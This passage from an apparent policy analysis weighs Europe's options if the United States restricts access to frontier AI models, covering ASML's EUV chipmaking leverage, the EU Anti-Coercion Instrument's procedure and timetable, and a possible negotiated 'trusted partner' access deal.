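Lagarde also wants Europe to become indispensable to the AI supply chain. It already is in one part of that chain, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips. Inside these machines, mirrors made by the German company Zeiss direct the light onto a silicon wafer.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses ASML's machines to make Nvidia's AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea use them to make memory chips, and the American companies Intel and Micron also have them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't buy anything from ASML, but without its machines they would have no new generations of chips to train models on.

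If the Netherlands stopped delivering the machines, AI developers might not notice any shortage of chips for a year. A chipmaker needs months to install and adjust a new machine, and then months more to turn wafers into finished chips.

Stopping maintenance would work faster, because the machines need regular attention and spare parts from ASML. For example, a plant that had 50 machines and lost two a month without ASML's help would have 38 left after six months, or 76% of its capacity. Real plants might lose machines more slowly at first, then quickly as they ran out of parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable machines remotely, which officials had discussed in case China invaded Taiwan. Doing that in response to a trade threat would be extremely disproportionate.

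A US order can stop a hosted model within hours, so Europe would suffer for months before restrictions on ASML did much harm to the United States. Threatening those restrictions might still influence Washington sooner, since investors and chipmakers would react to the announcement, but a European bank with an urgent backlog couldn't count on that.

Stopping maintenance of EUV machines would also be hard to aim at the United States. Most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, which would have done nothing to Europe. Stopping maintenance there would hurt American AI developers, but also everyone else who needs advanced chips, including European data centres. Europe could instead stop servicing only the machines in the United States, such as those at Intel's factories and TSMC's Arizona site. That would be fairer to Taiwan, but Taiwan could still export AI chips to America.

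The United States can retaliate against ASML directly. ASML developed the light source for its EUV machines at its subsidiary in San Diego, and an American ban on exporting the parts could stop it from building any. Under its export rules, the United States also claims authority over some foreign-made equipment that contains American parts or technology. It can use these rules to forbid a sale, but they give it no obvious way to force ASML to sell. So far, the pressure over ASML's exports has mostly come from the United States. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines from China since 2019, after US lobbying.

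Using this leverage would be expensive for Europe. ASML had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, including €6.5 billion from maintaining and upgrading machines already installed. The Netherlands would bear much of the loss, although the whole EU would share any benefit. A European embargo would also lead customers and investors to put more money into replacements, though a competitor to ASML would probably take many years to develop. The US Commerce Department has already agreed to support xLight, an American start-up developing a different light source, with up to $150 million.

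ASML gives Europe the most leverage if another country denies it access to AI for years. A country that wants to lead in AI for a decade needs new chipmaking machines throughout, and a long dispute would leave time for a shortage to affect it. ASML gives Europe almost no leverage against a short security restriction, and it made no difference in June 2026.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

Since December 2023, the EU has had a legal tool for responding to economic pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It applies when a foreign country uses, or threatens to use, measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision that is theirs to make. If the US government threatened to cut off access to AI models unless France dropped its digital tax, the EU would have a strong case that the instrument applies.

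The June order would not have qualified, because the US government demanded nothing from Europe. A lasting denial of access would qualify only if it came with a demand.

Countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on exports and imports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property. The EU could use them to restrict sales of ASML's machines, but it could also choose targets that hurt Europe less. Restricting American cloud or AI services would be an odd response to a threatened cut-off, because it would cause much of the damage Europe was trying to avoid. Tariffs on American goods that Europeans can easily buy elsewhere would make more sense.

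The procedure is slow, taking about 15 months if all the time allowed is used. The European Commission has about four months to examine a case, and national governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it amounts to coercion. The Commission negotiates with the other country, and if that fails, it has about six months to propose countermeasures. Governments then vote on the countermeasures, which should take effect within another three months. The EU could go faster in an emergency, but it is unlikely to act fast enough to help a bank whose staff can do the model's work by hand for only ten days.

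Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a finding of coercion needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can block the decision, but the United States could try to win over several, especially those that rely most on American troops. President Macron of France called for using the instrument during the Greenland dispute, but the EU had not triggered it when Trump backed down.

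The long timetable is less of a problem if the instrument works as a deterrent. Trade disputes often last for years, and an American company with large European sales would start worrying when the Commission opened its examination. But the threat becomes a little less convincing each time the EU leaves the instrument unused.

### Negotiated access

The June order seems to have affected Europe by accident, so an agreement might do more than retaliation to prevent another one. Three days after the order, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation on frontier AI and said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

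Around the G7 summit that week, Lutnick and European diplomats discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that could give close US allies special access to the newest models, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Virkkunen asked Washington to avoid "discriminatory" steps against partners. By 25 June she had raised the ban with the Trump administration and spoken to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. The talks do not seem to have produced a published agreement, and US vetting for Mythos 5 was still in place in October, according to Lagarde.

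Before June the EU had bargained mainly with Anthropic. The Commission held what it called fruitful meetings with the company about terms for using Mythos securely through ENISA, EU sources told Il Sole 24 Ore. It also applied some pressure through its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

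The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the European market and fine developers that refuse. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after these powers took effect, though no public evidence shows that they were the reason. They are also a poor way to get a model for banks, because an official who may examine a model for risks can't pass it on to a bank that wants to check its own software, and a developer can't obey a European request if American law forbids it.

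OpenAI approached the EU with an offer while Anthropic was still holding back. IAPP reported that George Osborne, an OpenAI executive and former British finance minister, spoke of making sure that Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were properly defended. Rivalry between American developers gives Europe some bargaining power over each of them, but it doesn't help Europe against an order that covers both.

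A useful agreement would say which European organisations qualify, how quickly officials must decide, and how much notice users get before a restriction takes effect. A US president is unlikely to promise never to restrict a dangerous model, but a promise of notice is more realistic. Chipmaking offers a precedent. In August 2025 the Commerce Department gave Samsung and SK Hynix 120 days' notice that it was withdrawing their standing permission to take American equipment to their factories in China. That would be enough time for a bank that needs 60 working days, or 84 calendar days, to introduce a replacement model. The case also shows that approved users can lose their status.

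Europe can offer security commitments in return for access. In the August 2025 joint statement, it said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep AI chips from leaking to "destinations of concern", and the United States said it would try to make exports easier once they were in place. The two sides could extend this bargain to AI models, with European banks accepting checks on who uses Mythos and how the banks protect it. But Washington would still want to act at once in an emergency, so even a good agreement would probably contain an exception for the kind of situation that arose in June.

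### Responses to Lagarde's warning

Few people have publicly answered Lagarde's October warning directly, and US officials, Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to be among them. Rubio's talking points are the closest thing to an American reply, but they came before her autumn speeches. They were also instructions for diplomats, so their assurances don't bind the Commerce Department.

European politicians had made much the same argument before Lagarde. In May, when Anthropic was keeping the EU out of Mythos, Sandro Gozi, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe must have access but should also learn to protect itself without depending on private companies or foreign decisions, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026), an opinion article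 of 30 June, also called on Europe to change course before it was too late.

There has also been little independent analysis since the speech. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, and dated 13 October, links the brief June shutdown to Europe's growing desire for its own AI. As the title suggests, the United States could ease these fears itself. It has a commercial reason to do so, because a bank that trusts its American supplier has less need to pay for a European one.
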